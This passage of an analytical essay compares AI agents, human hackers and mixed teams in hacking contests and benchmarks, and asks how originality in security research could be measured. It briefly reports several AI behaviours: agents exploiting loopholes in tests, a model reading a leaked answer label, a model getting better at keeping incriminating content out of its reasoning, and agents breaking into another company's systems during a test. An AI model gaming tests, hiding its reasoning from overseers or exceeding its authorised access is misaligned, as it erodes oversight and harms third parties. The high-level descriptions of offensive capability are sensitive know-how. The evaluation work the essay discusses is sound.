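In *Hephaestus*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese Academy of Sciences propose a "Cybersecurity AI Scientist", a group of specialised agents that would take a research project from the first question to the finished paper. They report no experiments or discoveries, and they give no test for whether a result is new. They expect a division of labour much like Kettle's, in which a few senior researchers set the questions, constraints and standards for success while agents do most of the rest.

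To check whether a result is sound, Li and colleagues want agents to work on replicas of real systems and in isolated practice networks, and to keep records that others can inspect and replay. Kettle insisted on testing live websites because many attacks that look good against one server fail against realistic combinations of servers. But most of his targets are anonymous and their owners may since have fixed them, so outsiders can't repeat his tests. Recreating the affected combinations in a laboratory would let other researchers confirm the attacks. They could then ask specialists other than Kettle whether the ideas were new.

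## AI agents, human hackers and mixed teams compared

No second researcher worked on Kettle's 30,000 websites without AI for the same few months, so we don't know what a person could have invented alone. Direct comparisons between AI and people mostly involve less original work, especially CTF contests, where everyone attacks the same constructed puzzles. The designer of a CTF challenge has already worked out a solution, so a contestant who reaches it unaided may be P-creative, in Margaret Boden's terms, but is rarely H-creative. A solution the designer never imagined earns the same points as the intended one.

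Contests can still test part of the disagreement. If AI can't match human creativity, people should keep a lead on the hardest challenges. If Thomas Ptacek is right that most of the work needs little originality, agents should do well on almost all the others.

### Hack The Box, March 2025

Hack The Box, which sells hacking practice and training, partnered with Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, to hold a contest between autonomous agents and experienced human teams on 14–16 March 2025. In *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, Petrov and Volkov (2025) report for Palisade that six AI teams entered seven agents, including two from Palisade. Four of the seven solved 19 of the 20 challenges.

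The best agent, CAI, finished 20th, in the top 5% of the 403 registered teams, or the top 13% of the 158 that solved at least one challenge. The second figure is fairer, because many of the teams that solved none may never have tried.

The challenges suited the agents, because Palisade aimed for a difficulty at which one of its own agents would solve about half of them and used only code-breaking and reverse-engineering puzzles that contestants could solve on their own computers. The best human teams were as fast as the agents, and some of their members said this was because they were professional players who already knew the standard techniques. The contest therefore mainly compared how quickly each side could apply known methods.

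In *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), CAI's developers claim that their agent ranked higher, at sixth overall, during the first three hours, after which they paused it. Both rankings can be correct, because the human teams had another 45 hours to overtake it. The final ranking is a better guide to what CAI could solve, though the early one is good evidence of its speed.

A second contest a week later, Cyber Apocalypse, showed how much such rankings depend on the harness. It had 62 challenges, more varied than those in the first contest, and 8,129 registered human teams. CAI, which came from an outside company, solved 20 challenges and came 859th. Palisade's own best agent, a version of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, had also solved 19 of 20 in the first contest but now solved only 5 of 62. The drop reflects the harness rather than a loss of creativity, since about two-thirds of the new challenges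 required contestants to interact with another machine, and Palisade hadn't designed its harness for that.

### NeuroGrid, November 2025

Hack The Box held a larger contest, NeuroGrid, eight months later. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* (2026) compares 958 human-only teams and 120 AI teams that attempted at least one of 36 challenges over 72 hours. People oversaw the AI teams' agents, so these were mixed teams.

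Across all teams, the AI teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of the human-only teams. This partly reflects who entered, since fewer than half of the human-only teams completed any challenge, and people who bother to connect an agent may be more committed than casual players. Among the top 5% of each group, the ratio fell to 1.69.

The best human-only team nevertheless solved all 36 challenges, while the best AI team solved 32. This gap is weak evidence that people are better, because there were eight times as many human-only teams. If all 1,078 teams had been equally able, a human-only team would still have come first about 89% of the time (958 ÷ 1,078). A more informative result is that at least one human-only team solved three challenges that none of the 120 AI teams solved.

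Those three challenges may have been hard because they took many steps, needed an unusual tool or depended on obscure knowledge, rather than because they required originality. Help Net Security describes coding and reverse engineering, where the AI teams had their smallest advantage, as "creative" domains. But earlier that year, four agents had solved nearly every challenge in a contest made up of code-breaking and reverse engineering, so the label doesn't identify a kind of work that AI can't do.

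Among the top teams, the AI teams' clearest advantage was speed. The best AI teams worked three to four times faster than the best human-only teams, but among all teams that solved anything, AI teams were slightly slower on average.

### Professionals and agents on a live network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) used a working university network with about 8,000 machines rather than puzzles. The Stanford-led team paid ten professionals $2,000 each to look for vulnerabilities and asked them to spend at least ten hours on the task. It also tested six existing agent systems and its own new system, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising agent sends other agents to investigate promising leads.

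Each vulnerability earned points for its severity, from 1 for a minor finding to 8 for a critical one, and for its technical complexity. Complexity was the sum of two ratings, for how hard the flaw was to detect and how hard it was to exploit. Participants who confirmed a flaw without exploiting it lost a fifth of the exploitation rating instead of gaining all of it. For example, a critical flaw rated 5 for both detection and exploitation would earn 18 points with an exploit (5 + 5 + 8) and 12 without one (5 − 1 + 8).

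| Participant | Valid findings | Severity score | Complexity score | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highest-scoring professional | 13 of 13 | 44 | 67.4 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS with several models | 9 of 11 | 54 | 41.2 | 95.2 |
| Second professional | 8 of 8 | 45 | 45.0 | 90.0 |
| Third professional | 13 of 13 | 64 | 21.8 | 85.8 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 6 of 11 | 29 | 24.2 | 53.2 |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 4 of 7 | 26 | 12.6 | 38.6 |
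| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 4 of 5 | 12 | 7.4 | 19.4 |

The better version of ARTEMIS came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. On complexity alone it would have come third, well behind the leader, though neither score measures originality. The three systems that used GPT-5 had very different results. ARTEMIS and CyAgent had performed about equally well with GPT-5 on a standard set of CTF challenges, so CTF performance was a poor predictor of performance on the network.

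The most useful evidence about creativity is what the participants did after finding a weakness. The top professionals tended to investigate it further or use it to reach other machines, while ARTEMIS usually reported it and moved on. Eight of the ten professionals found that they could take control of Windows machines through a remote-access page. ARTEMIS had trouble using the page's graphical interface, so it looked up known flaws in the product, reported some minor ones and missed the serious problem.

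Lin and colleagues then gave ARTEMIS hints about four vulnerabilities that people had found but it had missed. ARTEMIS found each one at least once, and the researchers concluded that it had more trouble recognising a possible vulnerability than exploiting it. This suggests that it was weakest at guessing where a system might fail and following up on discoveries, both of which are likely to call for creativity. But it had only one attempt at each level of hint. According to the paper's table, it found the remote-access flaw when told only which machine to examine but missed it with the strongest hint, so luck had a large effect.

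The agents covered more ground than the professionals. ARTEMIS ran up to eight investigations at once, whereas one professional noted a vulnerable server and never went back to it. Both versions of ARTEMIS also exploited an old server that none of the professionals did. Modern browsers would not load its outdated page, so the professionals gave up, while ARTEMIS used a command-line program that could bypass the problem. In this case the agents' advantage was a more suitable tool rather than a more original idea.

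The paper's abstract compares ARTEMIS's cost of $18 an hour with $60 for a professional. The $18 version came seventh, with barely half of its findings valid. The version that came second cost $59 an hour, almost the same as a professional. Neither version's cost includes paying the researcher who watched the agents throughout.

The professionals had less time than a normal penetration test allows, and the network's staff permitted suspicious activity they would usually have blocked. Ten people are also too few for a reliable ranking. The models date from 2025, and later ones are better at following up on what they find. In the WordPress case of July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol kept building on its first discovery until it had full control.

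The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has a longer exercise of this kind, an attack on a simulated network that takes 32 steps. The exercise mainly tests persistence. An agent with a 95% chance of completing each step and no retries would finish all 32 only 19% of the time (0.95³²). With a 99% chance per step, it would finish 72% of the time, so a small improvement in reliability can turn an agent that usually fails into one that usually succeeds. Agents that can retry a step also need to remember what they have learned and abandon approaches that aren't working. But the designers planned the route and knew a solution to each step before the test began, so an agent can finish without inventing anything.

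### Students, an assistant and autonomous agents

In a university campus contest, students worked with an AI assistant while autonomous agents attempted the same challenges. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) studied 41 of the 95 contestants over 24 hours. The 17 challenges were new, which reduced the risk that the models had seen published solutions. Two or three of the challenges were nearly as difficult as those at the DEF CON hacking conference, whose contest is one of the hardest.

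Before the contest, 80% of the students expected to work with the assistant by trial and error, but the most common approach was to paste in the whole challenge and ask the assistant to solve it. When it suggested a command, students typically ran it and returned the output within 23 seconds, and they rejected fewer than 1% of suggestions. The challenges' author, who reviewed some of the conversations, thought many students were just passing messages between the AI and the computer.

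Some of the weakest players kept asking the assistant for a complete solution, hoping the next answer would work. This succeeded 13% of the time. Overall, people with little experience of using AI succeeded in 27% of their tasks, and students with more experience succeeded in 62%. The more experienced students may also have been better hackers, so the difference isn't necessarily due to how they used the assistant.

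The strongest players contributed ideas by telling the assistant what they suspected, which directions seemed promising and what they had noticed, such as a server that appeared to be delaying its replies on purpose. One student with no CTF experience also did well by repeatedly asking the assistant for explanations and using the answers to set it new tasks. As a group, however, the students trusted AI less after the contest, and only 44% still planned to use it for security work.

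Tang and colleagues paired four agent systems with three Claude models and let each of the 12 combinations attempt every challenge up to three times. The best combination solved 12 of the 17 challenges and scored 4,900 points, enough for second place among the human teams. It needed about four hours of running time and less than $100 of computing.

Most of the students Tang and colleagues studied were undergraduates, and 17 of the 41 had never entered a CTF, so the agent's second place doesn't mean it could beat elite hackers. Picking the best of 12 combinations also made a high score more likely than choosing one in advance would have. But many of the human contestants had access to the same AI models, so the result is evidence that an agent working alone could outperform most teams of students with AI assistance.

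Tang and colleagues attribute much of the gap to the students' poor prompts and missing context. Tools may matter as much, since the best agents could install programs and run commands themselves, while the students carried commands and results back and forth by hand. Agents with restricted tools also did much worse than agents with the same model and better tools.

The best agent's developers then retried the five challenges it had failed, with a person occasionally helping it. Together they solved two more, which raised the score to 5,700 and would have won the contest. One of the two required the agent to find the password for a program that needed a graphical display. The agent's computer had no display, and it used up its whole budget trying to get the program to run. A person told it to study the code instead, supplied a file that a firewall had blocked, and later suggested that it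 look at more of the code, and the agent worked out the rest.

Most of the human help, though valuable, removed practical obstacles. Only the advice to change approach and look more widely resembles a creative contribution, and it was very general. The developers also knew which challenges had defeated the agent and had extra time to try them, so the score of 5,700 isn't directly comparable with the other teams' scores.

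### Judging the people who build agents

The student-run CSAW competition, held in several regions, has a contest built around language models. In *AI In Cybersecurity Education*, Xi, Shao and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of entering it in 2025: people directing a model, autonomous agents, and a hybrid of the two. Autonomous and hybrid entries completed more of the challenges that required repeated testing and tool use. Teams chose how to enter, so this doesn't prove that autonomy caused the difference, but it fits the finding that students slowed their assistant down.

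CSAW is unusual in scoring creativity directly. In 2025, creativity accounted for 50% of a team's mark, compared with 30% for solving challenges and 20% for the presentation. But the judges assessed the originality and effectiveness of the team's prompts and agent design, so a team could score well for a clever agent that used ordinary attacks. They also required a full record of each solution and gave no points for a correct flag without the steps leading to it. Unlike a scoreboard, such records make it possible to see whether an idea came from a person or a model.

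At DEF CON's AI capture-the-flag contest in August 2026, about 200 teams built agents from AI models that the organisers supplied, according to 서울신문's *SK쉴더스 EQST, 글로벌 AI 보안 역량 입증…데프콘34 AI CTF서 글로벌 5위* (2026). The agents chose and carried out the attacks, while people competed on design and strategy. The fifth-placed team, from the Korean security company SK Shieldus, tuned its agents for different types of problem and decided which challenges to try first.

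### Codegate and Hack The Box in 2026

In July 2026 an autonomous agent competed in the final of Codegate, a major international hacking contest in Seoul. The Korea Times' *Mind against machine* (2026) describes it as a guest entrant that the organisers developed with KAIST, a Korean research university. 유's *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직* (2026) reports that the agent finished 18th in the general division, and cites the view that it still couldn't match human strategy and judgement on complex problems.

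The agent's 18th place at Codegate is disappointing, but its opponents used AI too. 유 also reports that skill in combining several AI models decided who won, which means the autonomous agent faced some very good mixed teams. The result covers only one system, so it doesn't set a limit on what other agents could have done with the same challenges.

Strong teams also used agents in Hack The Box's 2026 Global Cyber Skills Benchmark. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* reports that 17 of the top 25 teams had one, compared with 33 of the top 100. The headline refers to the previous year's NeuroGrid contest.

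Hack The Box doesn't claim that the agents caused these teams' success, and strong teams may simply have adopted agents earlier. Accounts that teams had registered as agents produced only 4.6% of the points, but that figure is hard to interpret because a person could submit a flag that an agent had found, or use AI without registering it.

The median solution arrived 13.8 hours into the contest in 2026, down from 26 hours in 2024, and fifteen teams solved every challenge, up from two. But the challenges and the contestants also changed, so the company can't say how much of the improvement came from AI. Its chief executive concludes that human judgement and technical skill are becoming more important, though the company sells training in those skills and so has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

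### DEF CON 2026

DEF CON's main contest drew 686 teams to its qualifying round in May 2026, up from 195 the year before, and 12 reached the final in August. BlueWater, an international team, won. 0x4b52, a team of about 30 Koreans, came second, according to 김 (2026), in *세계 해킹 올림픽서 순수 한국팀 첫 세계 2위...'데프콘 34'서 시선*.

The DEF CON CTF 34 final did not compare humans with AI. 이 reports in *韓 화이트해커, 데프콘 CTF 34에서 2위·3위 달성…2022년 이후 최고 성적 기록* that the organisers restricted and penalised AI-only solutions in the qualifying round, then allowed unlimited use of AI in the final. An autonomous agent would have been at a disadvantage in qualifying however well it could hack, so the rules partly explain why no purely AI team was among the leaders.

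The final also differs from most of the contests above because teams attack each other's systems while repairing their own and keeping them running. In some challenges, they also compete to hold a lead over all the other teams. An exploit may stop working when an opponent fixes the flaw, and a careless repair can take a team's own service offline. An agent that can solve a fixed puzzle through repeated attempts may struggle when the target changes and mistakes have consequences.

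Agents may do worse in harder contests for practical reasons as well as for any lack of creativity. Tang and colleagues found that agents often failed because they couldn't operate a program or keep up a long interaction with a server. They advise organisers who want to resist full automation to use more challenges that require these skills, as long as people can still solve them fairly. This would make agents do worse without making the challenges more original. Agents also face much stronger people in a contest like DEF CON's. In NeuroGrid, the AI teams' advantage shrank as the human opposition improved, and it was smaller on the hardest challenges than on those of medium difficulty.

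After the DEF CON final, contestants argued about whether BlueWater had bought its victory. The team was rumoured to have spent $50,000 on AI. 김 (2026), in *[기자수첩] 해킹 올림픽 '데프콘 2026'이 보여준 것*, reports that one member denied this, saying the real figure was lower but declining to disclose it. Teams without sponsors complained that they couldn't compete on spending.

Spending alone didn't determine the rankings. 0x4b52 came second with a fairly small team and modest use of AI. A member of the seventh-placed team, which had about 100 people, said his team should have finished in the top three if rankings had followed spending. He thought using language models well had replaced knowing hacking techniques as the main skill.

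A contestant who said he belonged to BlueWater credited the win to veterans of the contest and said AI hadn't replaced their experience, knowledge and judgement. Winners naturally prefer this explanation to one about their budget, but other evidence makes it plausible. The students who did best with an AI assistant told it what to look for, and James Kettle found that he helped his system most by recognising which of its odd results were important.

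However, a team can win a contest through experience rather than creativity. A veteran may know from earlier finals which challenge to attempt first, when opponents are likely to repair a flaw, or when an agent is wasting time.

AUTOCRYPT (2026), a Korean vehicle security company, makes a similar claim for mixed teams based on a smaller DEF CON contest on hacking cars. It says its researchers ran several AI agents at once, reviewed their findings and decided what to do next. The team solved every challenge within the first 25 hours of the 50-hour contest and beat 82 other teams, after finishing third the year before. In its press release, the company credits the combination of AI and expert judgement, but the result doesn't show what each contributed. Measuring that would require testing the same experts and agents separately on comparable challenges.

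## How creativity in hacking could be measured

Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both took control of V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, in the same ExploitBench task, which supplied a known flaw (CVE-2023-6702). Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview exploited the flaw using a plan that two experts had discussed privately and dismissed as too complex. Astra failed to exploit it. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra then recalled a different V8 flaw, worked out a technique from it, and used that to take control. ExploitBench gives full credit for either route, so the scores do not distinguish Mythos Preview's unpublished idea from Astra's recall of a published flaw.

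### Why success rates don't measure originality

Astra's result is an example of contamination, because the flaw it recalled was evidently in its training data. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench's 41 flaws, even with the least reasoning OpenAI tried, and OpenAI warns that exposure to old vulnerabilities may have inflated the score. OpenAI could tell that the model was recalling in this case, but if a model recalls a technique and its output doesn't give the source, the model may appear to have worked it out.

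Tests with planned solutions, such as the CTF challenges in the widely used Cybench benchmark, have a different weakness, which is that somebody has already solved the problem. ExploitBench also leaves little to discover, since it gives the model a description of each flaw and the patch that fixed it. Just knowing that a solution exists helps, because it gives the solver a reason to keep trying. Researchers examining real software rarely know this. When Adam Kues told his model that WordPress contained a serious flaw, he did not yet know whether it did.

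An agent can depart from the planned solution without being original. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) analyses 252 solutions that agents produced for problems in AI research. Only three (1.2%) kept the label "novel" after manual review. Agents that abandoned standard techniques were more likely to exploit a loophole in the test than to produce a valid new approach.

Success rates also become less informative as models approach the maximum score, a problem researchers call saturation. Mythos Preview solved every Cybench task and scored 83.1% on CyberGym, in which agents reproduce known vulnerabilities. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that OpenAI's models went from 27% to 76% on a CTF test between August and November 2025. By September 2026, OpenAI had retired its internal CTF test because it was saturated. On ExploitBench, the best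 model in May took full control in 21 of the 41 tasks, and Astra had a perfect score by the start of September, though the two companies didn't run the benchmark in exactly the same way.

Harder tests leave models room to improve, but a harder challenge doesn't necessarily require more originality. The security company Irregular tests models on current software and hardware, with no planted flaws, and groups the challenges by how hard it expects them to be. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14%, 15% and 17%. Both models solved a larger share of the hard challenges than of the medium ones. If people can't predict which challenges will be hard for a model, they can't assume that solving a "hard" one took more creativity.

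Researchers therefore need to examine how an agent succeeded. *StealthBench* (2026), a benchmark for how well agents avoid detection, similarly criticizes existing security tests for measuring what agents achieve but not how they achieve it.

### Zero-days and recent flaws

Zero-days offer some protection against contamination. When Irregular tested Astra, the model found that an app with permission to read a phone's text messages could also change or delete them. It examined the phone's software, tested the idea on databases it had created, then altered the target message. If nobody had found this flaw before, the model must have worked out at least part of the attack itself.

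A model can't have memorised the answer to a zero-day, but it may have memorised the method it used to find it. The phone flaw sounds like a missing permission check, a familiar kind of mistake, though Irregular withheld the details needed to confirm this. Counting zero-days is therefore a good way to measure skill on unfamiliar code, but measuring originality requires placing each one on the four-level scale.

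Another option is to test a model on flaws that became public after its training data ended. OpenAI built such a test from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra took control far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and found two more zero-days, which it used in an exploit chain. Memory therefore can't explain all of Astra's success on the older flaws. Anthropic ran a similar test with its 12 smart-contract exploits, all reported after 1 January 2026.

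Unlike a search for zero-days, this kind of test lets researchers count failures, because they know that each flaw exists. However, 20 flaws is a small sample, and the test can't be used on newer models whose training data includes those flaws. Disclosure dates can also be misleading, since developers sometimes publish a fix before they announce the flaw. The test isn't suitable for comparing people with AI, because human contestants may already have read about the flaws.

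Keeping the tasks private avoids some of these problems. SRE-Bench, a reverse-engineering test, has 262 tasks based on 19 programs that its designers never released. OpenAI reports that Astra solved 99.2% of them within four attempts, compared with 68.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra can therefore work out what a program does without having seen it before. But a model can do this with standard methods, just as it can exploit a new flaw with an old technique.

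### Rediscovering unpublished ideas

A rediscovery test measures more directly whether a model can invent a technique. In James Kettle's test, some models came up with his unpublished protocol ruler technique about 5% of the time without a hint. Kettle had already used the technique, so he knew that it worked and could recognise it in an answer.

The test can also miss originality. A model that proposed an equally good method Kettle had never thought of would fail unless he noticed its value. A model that passes is P-creative at most, because a person had the idea first. If its training data included the older trick from which Kettle derived the protocol ruler, the model needed only one more step. The wording of the question can also reveal part of the answer, since the person writing it knows what answer they hope to get.

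Publishing the test makes it unreliable for later models. Kettle's paper contains the questions, the hint and the answer, including a one-sentence summary of the technique. A model trained on the paper could reproduce the answer, and an agent with web access could look it up. Researchers can still use the test offline to compare models whose training data predates the paper. Keeping a test secret would let researchers reuse it, but outsiders couldn't check whether the questions were fair or the answers were marked correctly.

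One compromise is to prepare many rediscovery tests, publish a few as examples and keep the rest sealed. The organisers could publish cryptographic fingerprints of the sealed tests, as Anthropic did with its vulnerability reports, so that they could later prove they hadn't changed the answers. Each test would become public after its last use.

OpenAI has built a comparable test in biology. Scientists wrote down 52 laboratory procedures they had used, changing several steps in any that came from a publication. For each procedure, they wrote three questions in which they described something that had gone wrong and asked for the cause. Twelve other experts took the test for comparison. Hackers could contribute unpublished methods in the same way, though they would probably expect payment for giving up a valuable secret.

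Even when the answers are sealed, a model can still find clues in the test itself. In another of OpenAI's biology tests, the model had to choose among five proteins without being told how many were correct. Some early versions of Astra worked out that there was only one, because a label in the test's software included "single_true". Anyone designing a rediscovery test has to check everything the model can see, including file names and settings.

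### How many attempts a test needs

Kettle's percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts he made. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of finding the method on each attempt. It would still have about a 36% chance of failing 20 times in a row (0.95²⁰), and a researcher who stopped there would report 0% for a model that can find it. Reducing this risk below 5% takes 59 attempts (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048). If Kettle made only a few attempts, his 0% results may not mean that the models were incapable of finding the method.

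Comparisons between models have the same problem. Kettle's success rate rose from 5% without the hint to 30% with newer models and the hint. A rate of exactly 5% requires at least 20 attempts, so suppose he made 20 in each case and succeeded once, then six times. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if the chance of success hadn't changed. The seven successes could fall among the 40 attempts in 18,643,560 ways, and in 852,720 of them the first group has no more than one success, so the probability, or *p*, is about 0.05.

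Researchers often treat 0.05 as the threshold for taking a result seriously. But this calculation is one-sided, so it counts only improvements. If Kettle would have been equally interested in a decline, the probability doubles to about 0.09. Comparing the older and newer models when both had the hint gives stronger evidence. No successes in 20 against six in 20 would give a one-sided *p* of about 0.01. With 100 attempts in each group, even the rise from 5% to 30% would be very strong evidence of a difference.

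These calculations assume that the researcher chose the question before seeing any results. Kettle tried different wordings until one worked. This is a sensible way to learn how to use a model, but it can exaggerate the model's success rate. Running fresh attempts with the chosen wording would correct for this.

### Variety without value

Researchers could also measure how varied a model's ideas are. This would show whether a thousand attempts produce many approaches or repeat the same one. Nearly all of Mythos Preview's 181 Firefox exploits, for example, used the same two bugs. But it is hard to define what counts as a different approach, because two exploits may look very different and still rely on the same idea.

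In *Can LLM Agents Discover?*, Bhushan, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested several ways of measuring variety in AI agents' attempts at machine-learning competitions. Three people rated 300 attempts on a five-point scale, from routine to transformational, according to how much each differed from the same agent's earlier attempts. For example, changing a setting counted as routine, while combining several models instead of using one counted as exploratory. The researchers then checked which automatic measures agreed with these ratings.

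Scores from GPT-5, used as a judge, most closely matched people's ratings of originality, with a correlation of 0.73 (1 is a perfect match). The correlation was 0.64 for software that measured how much an attempt's plan and code differed from the most similar earlier attempt. Another measure of distance had a correlation of −0.33, so it tended to score attempts higher when people found them less original.

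Bhushan and colleagues also compared the agents' solutions with people's public solutions. On average, the agents' solutions were more unusual than those of human medal winners but performed worse. Producing something different is easy if it doesn't have to work, as when a fuzzer generates ten million random files.

*CreativeBench* (2026) proposes multiplying a solution's quality by its novelty and averaging the result over many attempts. A useless solution scores zero however novel it is. In a sample, rankings by this score had a correlation of 0.78 with rankings by experts. But an average can hide an agent's best result, which matters most in security research. Suppose novelty runs from 0 to 3 and quality from 0 to 1. An agent with three working but mildly novel solutions, each scoring 1, averages 1. So does an agent that fails twice and then produces a working solution that scores 3. That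 third solution might be a new class of vulnerability, so a test should report each agent's best result as well as its average.

Judging usefulness too early can also miss valuable discoveries. *Measuring the Creativity of Frontier LLMs in Automated Research* (2026) studies a process in which a model repeatedly changes a program, keeping each change that immediately improves the result and discarding the rest. Some of Kettle's most important clues would have failed such a test. For example, a memory leak unrelated to his goal prompted him to add the check that later uncovered response forking.

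### Prior art and blind judges

To call an idea historically new, researchers have to search for prior art, meaning earlier work that contains it. Bhushan and colleagues had an unusually good record to search, with between 877 and 3,747 public solutions for each competition. Software picked out the most similar human solutions, and GPT-5 judged how different the agent's approach was. Even so, an idea that no contestant had published might have appeared in a textbook.

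Hacking has no comparable collection. Descriptions of attacks are scattered across conference talks, vulnerability reports and blog posts in many languages, and different people may use different names for the same technique. A search can prove only that a technique is old. Its value also depends on how well the searcher knows the subject. Someone unfamiliar with it might have missed Orange Tsai's work on Apache, which Kettle recognised as a partial precedent for Shared-Parser Confusion.

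Experts could rate each discovery without knowing who made it. Otherwise they might favour people, or be more impressed by an ordinary idea because a machine produced it. Kettle's experiment had no such blinding. Bhushan and colleagues' three raters agreed fairly well, scoring 0.72 on a measure where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But they compared each attempt only with earlier ones by the same agent, and judging whether an attack is new to the world takes much more knowledge.

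For some techniques, only a few dozen people may be qualified to judge, and they might recognise a colleague's work from its style. They may also know of similar methods they aren't free to discuss. Hindsight is another problem, since a combination that everyone missed for ten years can seem obvious once somebody explains it, as with the HTTP/2 Bomb.

AI judges could help sort a large number of ideas, but they shouldn't make the final decision. With a correlation of 0.7 or 0.8, they can still misjudge many individual ideas, and the evidence for AI creativity in hacking rests on a few exceptional results. Another reason for caution is that Bhushan and colleagues asked GPT-5 to judge work that included its own.

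### Recording who contributed what

Blind judges can assess an idea, but working out whose it was requires a record of who chose the target, first suspected a weakness, designed each test and recognised what the result meant. Kettle's logs made it possible to credit the dangling byte mainly to an agent and response forking largely to him. Outsiders can't assign credit for the HTTP/2 Bomb without knowing what Calif's researcher asked Codex to do.

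A log won't include a conversation over lunch, or the years of experience that went into a harness. A model's written reasoning can also be incomplete. OpenAI found that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, and less likely to include incriminating information. The commands a model ran and the results it received are more reliable evidence than its stated reasons for running them.

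Assigning credit is easier when people aren't allowed to contribute ideas. When OpenAI asked Astra to attack a widely used browser and an operating system, experts supervised the work for safety and checked the results, but they couldn't suggest where to look or warn the model about dead ends. Astra had a working browser exploit after 29 hours. The experts then discovered that the version it had attacked lacked some of the usual defences. They asked it to adapt the exploit to the official release, which took another 12 hours.

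The experts didn't tell Astra how to do this, but they noticed that its first success wasn't realistic. Calif's researchers similarly questioned whether real servers would have the deep folders Claude's nginx exploit needed. A useful record should therefore include people's corrections and objections as well as their suggestions.

### OpenAI's Critical threshold

Novelty also appears in one of the official thresholds that AI companies use to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. A model reaches the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that, with suitable tools and no human help, it can find flaws in many hardened critical systems in real use and turn them into "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels". The second is that it can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies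 for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a general goal.

OpenAI says that novel operations generally pose the most serious threat because they are "unpredictable and scarce". Its examples are novel zero-days and novel methods of command and control, which attackers use to send instructions to computers they have broken into. These could differ greatly in originality, since a novel zero-day may be just another buffer overflow, while a novel method of command and control could be a new technique. The condition doesn't specify how new a strategy has to be, or to whom it has to be new.

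On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. On 1 September it concluded that Astra had. OpenAI cited the perfect ExploitBench score, the test on recent V8 flaws, and the attacks on the browser and the operating system. In the browser attack, Astra escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer when somebody opened a file. In the operating system attack, it went from an ordinary user account to full control.

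This evidence fits the condition about zero-days, which OpenAI's summary of the decision closely follows. The company doesn't claim that Astra devised a new attack technique, although it has withheld how the exploits work. Astra also had web access during these attacks, so it could have looked up published methods. The Critical label is therefore evidence of skill and autonomy, but it is little help in judging originality.

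Whether Astra meets the condition about zero-days is also debatable. The condition requires "many" hardened systems, but OpenAI's most detailed evidence covers one browser and one operating system. Irregular, which tested the model with OpenAI's cooperation, reports no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI says that in these tests Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges but none of the seven in the hardest group. Astra exploited a common browser's JavaScript engine, but Irregular had switched off the sandbox. Irregular's results may differ from OpenAI's own because OpenAI gave Astra web access and up to 64 additional agents, whereas Irregular tested it without public internet access.

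OpenAI had good reason not to wait for certainty, since the label is meant to trigger safeguards before anyone gets hurt. A scientific claim about what the model can do should meet a higher standard. The definition may also change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in August it was rewriting the framework.

### A study comparing people, AI and mixed teams

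Existing contests and benchmarks mostly reward known methods. A study of originality could give 60 teams the same software and ask them to find new ways of attacking it. Twenty teams would be pairs of human researchers working without generative AI, 20 would be pairs of human researchers using AI agents, and 20 would be separate runs of the same agents working alone.

To compare AI with both ordinary professionals and people who have done original work, the organisers would recruit 80 experienced researchers, half of whom had already published an attack technique. They would assign the pairs at random, with equal numbers of published researchers in the human and mixed groups. Human pairs could use fuzzers and other conventional tools. When agents worked alone, a technician could repair broken equipment but not comment on the research. The organisers would also have to finalise the agents'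 harness before choosing the targets, so that its designers couldn't build in ideas about the targets.

Every team would have four weeks and $20,000. At $60 an hour, the rate for a professional in the Stanford-led study, two people working full-time would cost $19,200. The whole budget for agents working alone could go on computing, and mixed pairs could work fewer hours and spend the savings on computing. The teams' budgets would total $1.2 million, excluding judges and equipment. Elite researchers might charge more than $60 an hour, so the organisers should publish hours worked as well as costs.

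All teams would attack the same ten systems, running current software in a network sealed off because OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a security test in July 2026. For five of the systems, such as combinations of web servers, a program could check whether an attack had worked. The other five would be applications with written business rules, where a person would have to judge whether the behaviour an attack exploits is really a flaw. If people's advantage lies in understanding what designers took for granted, it should be larger on these five. The organisers would also try each successful attack on a hidden set of unrelated programs to see whether the technique was reusable or worked only on its original target.

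Each team could submit three discoveries. An editor would rewrite them in the same style and remove anything that revealed who had made them, and specialists would search for prior art. Five judges with no financial ties to AI companies or bug bounty platforms would then rate usefulness and novelty separately, using the four-level scale for novelty. They would also guess whether each discovery came from people, AI or both, so that the organisers could check the blinding. Some submissions would be obscure techniques already published elsewhere. If the judges rated these as new, their other ratings would be less trustworthy.

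The main result would be the number of teams in each group with at least one discovery that worked on the hidden programs and that four of the five judges rated as a new technique or a new class. The organisers would have to announce this measure in advance. With 20 teams per group, one successful team in one group against six in another would be borderline evidence of a difference. Because there are three pairs of groups to compare, a stricter standard would be sensible, such as dividing the usual 5% threshold by three, which would require one successful team against eight.

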